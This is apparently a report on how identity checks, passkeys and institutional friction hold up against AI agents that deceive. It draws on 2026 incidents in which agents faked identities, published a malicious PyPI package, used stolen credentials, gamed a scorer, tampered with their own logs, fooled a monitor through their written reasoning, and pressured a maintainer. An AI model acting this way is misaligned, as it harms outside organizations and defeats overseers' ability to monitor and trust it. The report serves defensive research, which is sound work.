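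Mythos 5 could not find a free phone number, and then could not find money to pay for one. It eventually registered through a disposable e-mail provider that PyPI had not blocked. The September assessment confirms this account and indicates how much the checks slowed the model. In a run of 1,881 actions, it spent roughly 475, from about action 85 to about action 560, trying e-mail providers and looking for a phone number or the means to buy one. It did not publish the package until around action 1,400.

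A fraudster might have looked for an easier target, but the model kept going until it found a provider with weaker checks. Against a party that can keep trying, a website's identity check is only as strong as the weakest provider the website accepts. PyPI accepted that provider, so the stricter providers' phone checks only delayed the model.

A model's own description of its limits is not a reliable guide to when it will stop. Anthropic took the transcript at action 81 and asked the model questions about what it was doing. In one conversation, the model said it would abort if it encountered identity verification that looked genuine. In the original run, it was soon asked for a phone number and spent hundreds of actions trying to get one.

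PyPI's automated security systems removed the package within an hour, which limited its spread, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check whether they are dangerous, although in July they appeared to be victims. Most of these installations were screening that worked as intended. But one company's scanner leaked its login credentials to the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. This was the model's only way into a real company.

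Mythos 5 passed itself off as an ordinary user to automated registration systems, and programs installed what it published, so it didn't have to persuade anyone. In the other three incidents, the models got in by technical means such as exploiting weak passwords or using a password they found in a file. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

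### Hugging Face, where the agents tried to fool a program

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much larger. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes the findings of OpenAI and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test exchanged about 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised from a file-sharing system. About 700 of them later joined the attack, using stolen credentials and technical flaws.

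Forlini doesn't mention the agents tricking anyone, at Hugging Face or elsewhere, into letting them in. The agents used plenty of deception, but its target was a computer program. They had already found a way to produce answers to their test without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers as legitimate. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

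A callback rule would not have helped Hugging Face, because there was no request to check. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the company found the intruder largely with its own AI-based defenses. OpenAI was slower. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

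The case does bear on hardening in one respect, because companies increasingly give approval and oversight to programs, and false stories can mislead programs too. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the PyPI transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. Demir had succeeded in the same way, by looking at what the code did rather than what the accounts said about it.

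Only one of the three cases, AISI's, tests whether people can resist manipulation by an AI agent. Anthropic's PyPI incident tests an identity check on a website, and the attack on Hugging Face did not involve manipulating anyone.

### How much the test conditions matter

All three organizations ran their tests without the safeguards that they or the models' developers apply when the public uses the models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, a misconfiguration had left it open in Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment. Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough in real time to intervene.

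The tasks were often faulty or close to impossible. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits, although some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Anthropic told the agents that there was no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from the hardest 22%.

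It is also unclear whether the models believed their targets were real. In July, Anthropic said the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

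Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they recreated AISI's test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave unsound reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

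These caveats matter a lot for estimating how often AI agents will attack outsiders, but less for judging the defenses. The people and websites targeted were real and didn't know they were part of a test, so Demir's doubts and PyPI's hour of delay were genuine. The defenses could still look better than they are, because the models seemed unsure whether their targets were real. A model that believed they were real, and had a reason to stay hidden, might have been more careful.

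Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task, and IST interprets all the summer's cases the same way. Anthropic's experiments suggest that having no further goal made some of the models easier to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of that run with an added notice from the company's system that access was not permitted. The share of replays in which the model touched the company's system fell from about 69% to about 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read pages or data. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference.

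A "no entry" sign is among the weakest defenses against a burglar, who already knows that entry is forbidden. It worked much better on Opus 4.7, because the model's mistake was largely about what it was permitted to do. Such a defense can therefore work better on an AI agent than on a criminal, if the agent would stop on learning that it had no authority. It would presumably do almost nothing against a system whose own goals gave it a reason to get in.

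### The xz backdoor and the problem of patience

Two years before the AISI incident, a human attacker used much the same method, with more success, on another open-source project, xz Utils, a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. During 2022, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin worked too slowly and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Over time he gave Jia Tan the authority to approve changes and publish new versions.

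In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published versions containing a backdoor that would have let an attacker into many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March, before the affected versions had reached most of those servers. He found it by accident while investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. Nobody has publicly established who was behind Jia Tan.

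Both attackers tried to get malicious code into a shared project, and both seem to have used extra identities to make it look as if independent people agreed with them. They differed mainly in how long they took. Willison's timeline of the AISI agent's attempt covers 34.5 hours, while Jia Tan spent more than two years. The agent arrived as a stranger, asked for approval at once, and argued when somebody objected, so suspicion of newcomers was a good defense against it. That suspicion would have been useless against Jia Tan by 2024, because Jia Tan had done two years of real work and no longer needed Collin's approval, and requiring a second approval doesn't protect a project when the attacker is one of the approvers.

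Collin faced pressure as well as deception. Whether or not the accounts that complained were real people, they were pressuring a tired volunteer, and running the code in a sandbox doesn't help with that. AI agents can apply pressure too. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident, outside any test, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, followed good practice and rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack to force the maintainer to reconsider.

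Jia Tan had to keep doing competent work for a long time to get a single chance at a single project. An AI system could do the same work on hundreds of projects at once, and maintainers would welcome much of it. None of the agents in the incidents disclosed in summer 2026 tried anything like this, and AISI's and Anthropic's agents had little reason to, because their exercises were short.

### From a few failures to a more capable system

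One refusal in one project is weak evidence of how often such refusals would happen. Even if the AISI agent's approach worked on nine projects out of ten, an agent that tried it on only one would fail one time in ten. The agent used its e-mails, fake reviewer and arguments to seek the same approval, and the same public warning undermined most of them, so they aren't independent trials.

The known cases may also make the defenses look more effective than they are, since an attack that worked and left no obvious trace would be harder to find. Anthropic's very large search makes this less likely for its own models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior. But these searches cover only the organizations' own records, and Anthropic's experience with the companies it contacted suggests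 that victims can't be relied on to report attacks missing from those records.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models attempt such attacks more often. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's then-new model attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors. But in Anthropic's recreation of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Training evidently makes a large difference to what a model attempts.

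Neither experiment measures whether the manipulation would work on real people. In both, AI models simulate the surroundings, including any people the tested model tries to fool, so a simulated maintainer who gives in is weak evidence of how a real one would respond. The AISI incident is still the most direct evidence on that question from the summer's disclosures, but the attempt was fairly clumsy. The agent's two accounts echoed each other in public, and the malware was obvious enough for a student to recognize.

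A more capable system would probably write better code and more convincing reviews. Demir's check would still work in principle, because anyone can run a program and watch what it does without trusting its author. But the check requires more skill when the code is better disguised, and someone needs a reason to run it, such as the suspicious code Demir saw or the half-second delay Freund noticed.

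## Identity verification

Sinan Can Demir settled the argument over the AI agent's code by running the code. An identity check might have weakened the trick earlier by showing the maintainer whether the two friendly accounts belonged to different people. But "identity verification" covers several checks, and most of them would not have shown that.

Suppose an accounts clerk receives an e-mail from someone who signs as the finance director of a supplier. The sender asks for future payments to go to a new bank account and attaches a contract. The clerk might want to know four things:

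| Question | A tool that addresses it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sender human? | Personhood credential | Who the person is, and who is giving them orders |
| Is the sender the finance director? | Digital identity wallet | Whether the director may change the account |
| Does the sender have authority to ask? | Signed mandate, or permissions on an account | Whether the request is honest |
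| Did the contract come from the supplier? | Signed content provenance | Whether the contents are true |

A human impostor passes a check that they are human but fails a check of their identity. The real director passes both but may need a colleague's signature to change the account. A fraudulent request can also come with a genuine contract.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposed a way for people to prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. A person first enrolls with an issuer, such as a government, using a passport or other evidence that at some point required them to appear in person. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then puts one on their phone.

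When a website later requests proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. This proof shows that the visitor holds a valid credential and hasn't yet used it on this site. The site receives no name, only a pseudonym that works nowhere else. Even if the issuer and the sites pool their records, they can't trace the visit or link it to the visitor's activity on other sites.

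The design assumes that AI systems can't pass for people offline and can't break the cryptography. The cryptographic assumption holds only if issuers keep replacing methods that attackers learn to break.

Much of the protection comes from the limit of one credential per person per issuer, which works better against large numbers of fake accounts than against a few. If GitHub had required a personhood credential for every account, AISI's agent could not have opened an account by itself, and a person helping it could have opened only a few, depending on the number of issuers. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one, and a person with credentials from three might then open three accounts. That would still be enough to stage a conversation between friendly strangers in a small software project, but far too few to repeat what happened in 2017, when bots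 sent nearly 18 million comments to a US government consultation on internet regulation.

In 2024 this was a proposal with a few precursors. Adler and colleagues described British Columbia's Person Credential as a particularly close one. They also pointed to systems tied to cryptocurrencies, such as Worldcoin, whose data collection several governments restricted. They illustrated the benefits with imaginary companies and did not report any measured reduction in fraud.

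### Digital identity wallets

People use a government wallet when a service needs to know exactly who they are. The state checks a person's identity, signs a digital version of their identity card, and ties it to a cryptographic key on their phone. When a service asks for details such as a name and an age, the owner approves the request. The phone then sends those details with the state's signature and proves that it holds the key. The service checks the signature against a key that the state has published. A criminal who copies the digital card but not the key can't use it.

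European Union countries had until 24 December 2026 to offer such a wallet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. In early December, a Latvian official responsible for the project said practically no country would meet the deadline and expected the wallet in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). It is too early to measure any effect on fraud.

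The planned app will also hold driving licences, disability certificates and education records, and state registers will confirm what rights go with them. This will let the wallet do some checking of what a person is authorised to do. A register of who may sign for a company would be more useful to the accounts clerk than the director's birth certificate.

The Latvian official described the wallet as optional, which is better for people who don't want one but limits its value as a defense. If a service also accepts a selfie with a driving licence, a deceiver can use that instead. Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can fake such pictures and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

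### Passkeys

People can be talked into typing a password in the wrong place. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, so the user has no password to give away. When someone sets up a passkey, their phone or computer creates the keys for one website. The site receives the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the owner's cloud account. To log in, the owner unlocks the device with a fingerprint or a PIN. The device then signs a random number from the site, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

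The browser offers a passkey only to the web address it belongs to. A victim who follows a link to a forged bank page therefore has no password to hand over, however convincing the message was. This makes passkeys a good candidate for defending against AI deceivers as well as human ones, because they don't depend on the victim noticing anything odd about the deceiver's style.

Passkeys are also by far the most widely used of these tools. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes them, puts the number in active use at 5 billion in *the state of passkeys 2026 global consumer and workforce report* (2026). In its April survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account. The British government is adding passkeys to GOV.UK One Login, which has more than 23 million users, as Jadhav reports in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (2026).

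Someone who has enabled one passkey may still log in with passwords elsewhere, however. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Yubico and Okta, two companies that sell login products, in which 43% of security professionals still logged in to work with passwords. A site that keeps passwords as a backup is still vulnerable to attacks on passwords.

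#### What happened at Japan's brokers

Japan's new rules for brokers are close to a national test of phishing-resistant login. In spring 2025, criminals hijacked brokerage accounts, sold the customers' shares and used the money to push up the price of obscure stocks they already owned. *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (Kirui, 2025) reports the regulator's count of 2,910 unauthorized transactions that April. In October, the Financial Services Agency (2025) amended its guidelines to require phishing-resistant login, and it later asked brokers to make such login mandatory by the end of June 2026 (Financial Services Agency, 2026).

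The agency counted between 158 and 340 break-ins a month from January to June 2026. The count was 18 in July, 42 in August and 43 in September, then rose to 168 in October. These figures appear in *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】リンクは開かず、ブックマークか公式アプリで確認する* (2026), a guide for worried customers by the Japanese company FORSMILE.

July's figure was almost 90% below that of the lowest month in the first half of the year, as one would expect if the new logins worked. But brokers were also taking other steps to stop the thefts, nobody has separated the effects, and the counts are provisional. October's figure was back in the earlier range, though that month's 139 unauthorized trades were still less than 5% of the number in April 2025.

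The regulator's figures don't explain the October jump, but two changes in the criminals' methods may have contributed. Criminals sent customers fake messages telling them to set up the newly compulsory passkey, and they stole passkeys from where customers kept them. Mimura (2026) reports in *SBI証券、Google・Appleアカウント乗っ取り経由で不正ログイン・取引の疑い* that the broker SBI Securities disclosed suspected break-ins in which someone first phished a customer's Google or Apple account, then used the passkeys or written-down passwords stored there.

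Another broker, SMBC Nikko, warned customers about the same danger in *パスキー等を保存している「Apple Account」や「Google アカウント」の乗っ取り被害にご注意ください* (2026), adding that it could neither inspect nor change the settings of customers' Apple and Google accounts. A broker that has replaced every customer's password with a passkey may therefore still depend on a password at another company. An AI system could also get in by taking over the account that stores the passkey, without having to break any cryptography.

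### Signed content provenance

Provenance tools check where a file came from. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file, adds facts such as the device and the time, and signs the bundle with a cryptographic key. The recipient's software then recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the file without adding a new signed record, the fingerprints won't match. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes the best-known standard, which Google built into its Pixel 10 phone cameras in 2025.

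E-mail has an older equivalent, in which the sending server signs each message so that the recipient's server can confirm which domain it came from. This catches a stranger who forges a company's address, but not someone who opens a real account under an invented name.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most authentic photographs still lack one and taking a screenshot can remove it. A valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are true either, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. Adler and colleagues describe a case that content checks miss altogether, in which a large group of fake accounts reposts only what real people wrote. Every post is authentic, but the accounts deceive readers by choosing which posts to amplify.

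Provenance works best where every genuine item carries a signature and the recipient can refuse anything unsigned. Newspaper readers are not in that position, but data center staff could be if the government signed every order to cut or restore power and the staff ignored unsigned orders.

### Accomplices, stolen accounts and borrowed authority

An AI system could pay a person to open accounts for it. The accomplice is human and has a real name, so they would pass both of those checks. Bots already get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, by sending them to workers who solve each one for a fraction of a cent. Adler and colleagues worry that personhood credentials could lead to similar "authentication farms" if services don't limit how the credentials are used.

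When each person can open only a few accounts, an AI system needs more accomplices, and any of them might report it. An AI system trying to create 30 fake supporters on a platform that allows three accounts per person would need ten accomplices. If each has an independent 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Without a limit, one accomplice could open all 30 accounts, and the chance would be 5%. Checking names as well gives the police somebody to question, so the threat of punishment matters again. But checking authority does the most to protect an institution. A hired stranger with a valid passport can't release a bank's money, so the AI system would have to recruit someone who can.

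Identity checks at sign-up don't protect against account theft, because the true owner has already passed them. Passkeys make accounts harder to steal, as long as the cloud account that stores the passkeys is secure. After a theft, only a new check helps. For example, a bank can ask customers to prove their identity again before a large transfer, preferably with something the thief didn't steal along with the login. Adler and colleagues propose a milder version, with credentials that expire or that the holder must reconfirm.

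Many accounts belong to automated systems, which can't provide a fingerprint. In Anthropic's PyPI incident, Mythos 5 got into a company's database with an automated scanner's login details. Limiting the scanner's authority would have helped, so that credentials for scanning software packages didn't also open a live database.

#### Agents with their owner's password

The same limit matters even more when a user deliberately gives credentials to an AI agent. Suppose a shop owner gives an agent the login for the shop's bank account to pay the bills, and the agent starts paying a supplier the owner never chose. The login correctly identifies the customer, but the bank can't tell which payments the owner made and which the agent made. Adler and colleagues describe the same problem on dating sites, where a verified person can secretly let an AI take over their conversations.

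Passkeys don't solve this because they confirm who logged in, not what that person intended. The title of White (2026), *Authentication does not equal authorization*, suggests the same distinction. The bank needs a separate credential for the agent, one that names the agent's owner and limits what the agent can do. The credential might allow the agent to pay five named suppliers up to $500 each until the end of the month. The bank would then refuse anything else, whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions, fallen under a criminal's control or acquired a goal of its own.

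Personhood credentials could help a little. An agent on an online marketplace could carry proof that some real person stands behind it, and the marketplace could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents if the agent cheated. Adler and colleagues expect owners with nothing to hide to volunteer such proof, which would make agents without it look suspicious. This is useful against agents with no owner or a dishonest one, but a misaligned agent with an honest owner would still carry valid proof. Adler and colleagues also accept that a trading partner sometimes needs to know which person an agent serves, and that this will probably require a fuller framework for verifying agents.

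#### The assistant everyone knows is an AI

None of the four checks helps when the deceiver is an assistant that people know is an AI. In DeepMind's example of the city planners, the planners know that their adviser is a machine and who supplied it. They have authorized it to advise them, and its reports do come from it. The assistant never misrepresented its identity, so it would pass every check and the planners would still be deceived.

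Checking provenance might prevent the assistant from using invented polls, if the planners accepted only those signed by a polling firm. The assistant could still commission several polls and pass on only the favorable results. Someone would have to examine the evidence independently to catch that, as Demir did with the code.

### The weakest provider, and checks on customers

Mythos 5 got around a phone-number requirement by finding a more lenient e-mail provider. An AI agent can keep trying providers without tiring, which improves its chances of finding one that will accept it. If a website accepts proof of identity from 20 providers, and each independently turns away an impostor 90% of the time, an impostor who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of getting past at least one.

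Human criminals also look for easier targets. In June 2025, Japan's regulator reported that the people attacking large brokers were moving to smaller ones that might have weaker security, as Kirui describes. That shift helped the large brokers, but it doesn't protect against an AI system that can use an account at any broker.

An institution that holds something unique is in a better position, because it can accept proof from only a short list of issuers. This conflicts with Adler and colleagues' wish for many issuers. Each additional issuer gives people more choice, but it is also one more that impostors can try to deceive. Common minimum standards and outside audits would ease the conflict, though someone would have to be willing to remove careless issuers from the list.

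Another approach is to require identity checks where an AI system would have to obtain computing power, payment services or hired labor. Banks already have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. Sellers of computing power could do the same, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

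Such checks would help most where purchases are large and sellers are few. A company renting out thousands of specialized processors can afford to interview the customer. Two hundred orders of $500 each, spread over dozens of resellers, are harder to catch unless the sellers share information. The checks would also miss a system that steals computing power, because it doesn't buy from anyone.

Payments may be a better bottleneck. Mythos 5 spent part of its run looking for a few dollars to buy a phone number and didn't find them. A system without its own account has to use an accomplice's, obtain cryptocurrency or divert money it manages for someone else, and each of these creates a record or a witness.

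Platforms that match workers with odd jobs have good reason to verify the workers, since customers let them into their homes, but they don't usually verify the customers. A courier could therefore carry equipment for an AI system while believing the job is for an ordinary business. Verifying customers as well would help prevent this, and would also protect workers from criminals who recruit couriers for stolen goods.

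A front company with a human director could pass all of these checks at signup. Sellers are more likely to detect one if they keep monitoring customers afterward. For example, if a customer registered as a bakery starts renting hundreds of processors, the seller can ask what they are for.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

People often have good reasons to be anonymous, and a dissident who must show a government identity wallet before posting is likely to post less. Adler and colleagues reply that a forum that only wants to keep out fake crowds can ask for proof of personhood without learning who anyone is. They also fear that institutions overwhelmed by AI deception will otherwise adopt something worse, such as a system that ties people's legal identities to everything they do online.

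That is a good reply on the cryptography, but it is less reassuring about how people would experience the system. Adler and colleagues concede that users may keep quiet because they wrongly believe they can be traced, and that websites could still track visitors in all the ways they do now. Readers might dismiss what people write if those people decline to verify themselves. A dishonest site could ask for a photograph of a passport and pretend that the credential required it.

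An identity check that collects pictures of documents can aid the deception it is supposed to prevent, because a leaked picture can help an impostor pass another check that relies on pictures. In October 2026, after leaks of customer data that included such pictures, Japan's Financial Services Agency urged financial companies to tighten their checks. It also urged them to start reading the chip in the document before a rule on chip-based checks takes effect in April 2027 (Mimura, 2026, *金融庁、本人確認書類の画像漏えいを受け対策強化を要請*). The remedy is to design identity checks that collect less data from customers.

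Exclusion is harder to fix. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may struggle to get or keep official identification. The researchers suggest that services use personhood credentials for optional extras instead of basic access, and that issuers offer other ways to qualify.

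Each of those other ways also has to withstand manipulation. If a bank opens accounts for people without papers because a charity worker vouches for them, an impostor can try to deceive the charity worker. Rather than turn these customers away, the bank could give them an account with a low monthly limit, which would cover wages and rent but be of little use for a large fraud, and raise the limit as it gets to know them.

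Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over everyone who needs them. A hostile government could withhold them from its critics. An issuer may be able to decide which services can use its system. The Indian government, for example, authorizes private companies to identify people by their national Aadhaar number. Competing issuers weaken this power, because people can go to another issuer if one turns them away. Audits and published source code make secret abuse harder.

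Issuers can also create credentials for people who don't exist. Adler and colleagues warn that corrupt issuers could produce fraudulent credentials for their own use. If an issuer let an AI system process its applications, a misaligned system could approve any number of fictitious applicants without having to forge a credential or recruit an accomplice. Auditors could catch this by checking a sample of credentials against their supposed holders, provided that they met those people in person.

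## Institutional friction: delays, second approvals and confirmation by another channel

An accounts clerk who can't tell whether a finance director's e-mail is genuine can still wait a day before paying, or ask a colleague to sign as well. These are examples of institutional friction, the extra requirements, usually of time or effort, that an institution deliberately places before an action that is hard to undo. Friction burdens honest people too, so the institution has to choose where to put it. A bank would lose its customers if it held every card payment overnight, but holding only the first large transfer to a new payee affects few of them and covers the payments that could ruin someone.

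A delay counters urgency, because a person who feels at noon that a deal is about to collapse may have doubts by the next morning. A second approver is another person the manipulator has to deceive, and one who hasn't just spent an hour being persuaded. Confirmation by another channel checks the request outside the conversation the manipulator controls. A limit caps the loss if everything else fails, though it doesn't expose the deception.

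### Four kinds of friction against a forged meeting

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent HK$200 million, about US$26 million, to fraudsters after a video meeting with a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation, of the company's chief financial officer. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator that does not name the company, describes how the fraud began with an e-mail inviting the employee to discuss confidential transactions. The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using public videos of the real officer, so there was no actual conversation. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. According to HKFP (2024), police told reporters that everyone else at the meeting was an imitation.

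Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but put the suspicions aside, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office in the UK. That was about a week after the first contact and after 15 transfers. According to Tech Monitor, Arup said its internal systems had not been compromised. The employee had the authority to make the payments, so the fraudsters didn't need to break in.

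A three-day hold on each transfer would have saved any money still waiting when the employee called head office. But the earlier transfers would have gone through, because the employee believed the story for much of a week. A delay helps more if someone checks the payments during it. For example, the bank could notify the real chief financial officer of every large payment on hold.

A second approver might not have helped, depending on who it was. According to The Standard, the fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting too. A colleague who had watched the same recording might also have approved the transfers. An approver in another office, who had seen only the paperwork, would have been harder to fool. A police inspector quoted there said that employees tend not to interrupt their bosses, so it helps if the second approver doesn't work for the person supposedly asking.

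Confirmation by another channel ended the fraud, and a call to head office before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money. The fraudsters had offered several channels, including e-mail, WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls, but they controlled them all. The person checking therefore has to choose the channel, using a number from the company's own records.

If the employee could have sent only HK$20 million a week without further approval, the company would have lost a tenth as much. A limit on each payment would have been much weaker, because the 15 transfers averaged about HK$13 million and the fraudsters could have asked for smaller ones.

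Hong Kong's police also advise people to ask a suspicious video caller to turn their head, and to watch for flaws in the picture. These checks will stop working as forgeries improve, but calling head office works no matter how realistic the video is.

### What happened when British banks had to pay for scams

The best evidence on payment friction comes from a British reimbursement rule. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorized push payment (APP) scams, in which a criminal persuades someone to send the money themselves. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half, which gives both a reason to prevent scams. A bank can question a suspicious payment or hold it, which British law now allows for up to four business days. It can also use Confirmation of Payee, a service that compares the name the payer typed with the name on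 the receiving account.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers the first year. The consultancy obtained data from 23 firms that handle 95% of payments on Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers, and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others. The monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from around 40,000 to around 35,000 a month.

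The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It attributes at least part of the fall to the rule because fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, which had the most room to improve. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because firms with unusually high fraud might have improved anyway. The 21% figure also reflects all the controls that banks strengthened, so we can't tell from it what a delay or a name check achieves alone.

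UK Finance, the banks' trade association, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that reimbursement is important but denies that it is stopping fraud. Its figures show losses to APP scams rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). These figures conflict with Frontier Economics' mostly because Frontier Economics counts a scam when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, which for a fake investment may be long afterward. Frontier Economics' method is better for judging whether the rule changed what criminals achieve, though it can't yet count slow scams that victims haven't discovered.

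The rule appears to have worked without making customers more alert. Only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about it, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in their behavior affected the amount of fraud. The PSR (2026) also reports no sign of people being significantly less cautious, even though victims recovered 88% of the money that the rule covers and expecting a refund could have made people careless. This is encouraging for defending against manipulation by misaligned AI, because a bank's control over a payment can work even when the customer still believes the lie.

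#### Where the fraud went

The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or transfers between a person's own accounts. International APP scams rose after it took effect, and people interviewed by Frontier Economics described criminals moving to routes outside the rule. A misaligned AI could use those routes too. Nobody knows how much of the rise the rule caused. If the rule caused most of it, the extra losses are about £39 million a year, more than half of the £73 million saved.

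Counting this possible displacement nearly eliminates the measured gain. The rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million before displacement. Subtracting £39 million for displacement and adding an estimated £18 million for the fall in scams not yet reported gives a result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

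Confirmation by another channel can also fail when the customer passes the confirmation code to a criminal. FF News reports that criminals talk bank customers into reading out the one-time passcodes sent to their phones, then use the codes to register the customers' cards in digital wallets and spend the money. A message stating exactly what the code will authorize would give customers a better chance of noticing the fraud.

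#### Singapore and Australia

After phishers stole about S$13.7 million from 790 customers of the bank OCBC around the end of 2021, Singapore required banks to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the software on a phone that approves payments. A thief who had tricked someone out of their login details could no longer set up a new phone and empty the account within minutes. Since December 2024, banks that fail in duties like this have had to compensate phishing victims, but not people who authorized the payment themselves.

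For those people, Singapore has a more drastic delay. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of someone who is being scammed and refuses to believe it. An order lasts up to 30 days, long enough to outlast a week-long deception like the one at Arup. But it also lets the state overrule an adult's decision about their own money.

A 2025 Australian law lets the government impose anti-scam duties on telecoms companies and digital platforms as well as banks. British banks want something similar. UK Finance points out that most scams start online or through telecoms, while only banks reimburse victims. The banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but they are right that a payment delay comes late, after a criminal may have spent weeks winning someone's trust.

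### Second approvers who don't really check

Requiring two people to approve something should make manipulation much harder, but only if the second person makes a separate judgment. Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether that happens. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving about 5,000 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required two nurses to check most of these doses. Only about 1% of the required checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse gave the second information that could influence the answer. The researchers found no clear link between the required checks and fewer errors.

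A finance department can easily make the same mistake, though the comparison is loose because medication errors are accidents and a manipulator is trying to get past the check. If the first approver forwards an invoice with the note "checked against the contract, please sign," they are asking the second to trust a colleague. To make a separate judgment, the second approver needs the original contract and some time, and preferably shouldn't know what the first one decided.

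People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too many requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings from prescribing software. Many of those warnings were unimportant, so overriding them was often sensible, but doctors who get used to overriding warnings may also override an important one.

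A manipulator can create fatigue on purpose. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor ignored or refused the requests for a while, then accepted one. The attacker got in even though the second channel worked as designed.

AI agents could cause approval fatigue unintentionally, because they can make far more requests than people do. If an agent asks for 100 approvals a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the approver will see a harmful request about once every 100 working days, after thousands of harmless ones. By then the approver may barely be reading the requests, so a misaligned agent might not need a convincing story.

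The obvious remedy is to require approval only for actions that would be hard to reverse. Institutions can also test their approvers. Airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine, partly to keep them alert. A bank could likewise plant forged payment requests and measure how many its approvers catch.

### When the deceiver is an AI system

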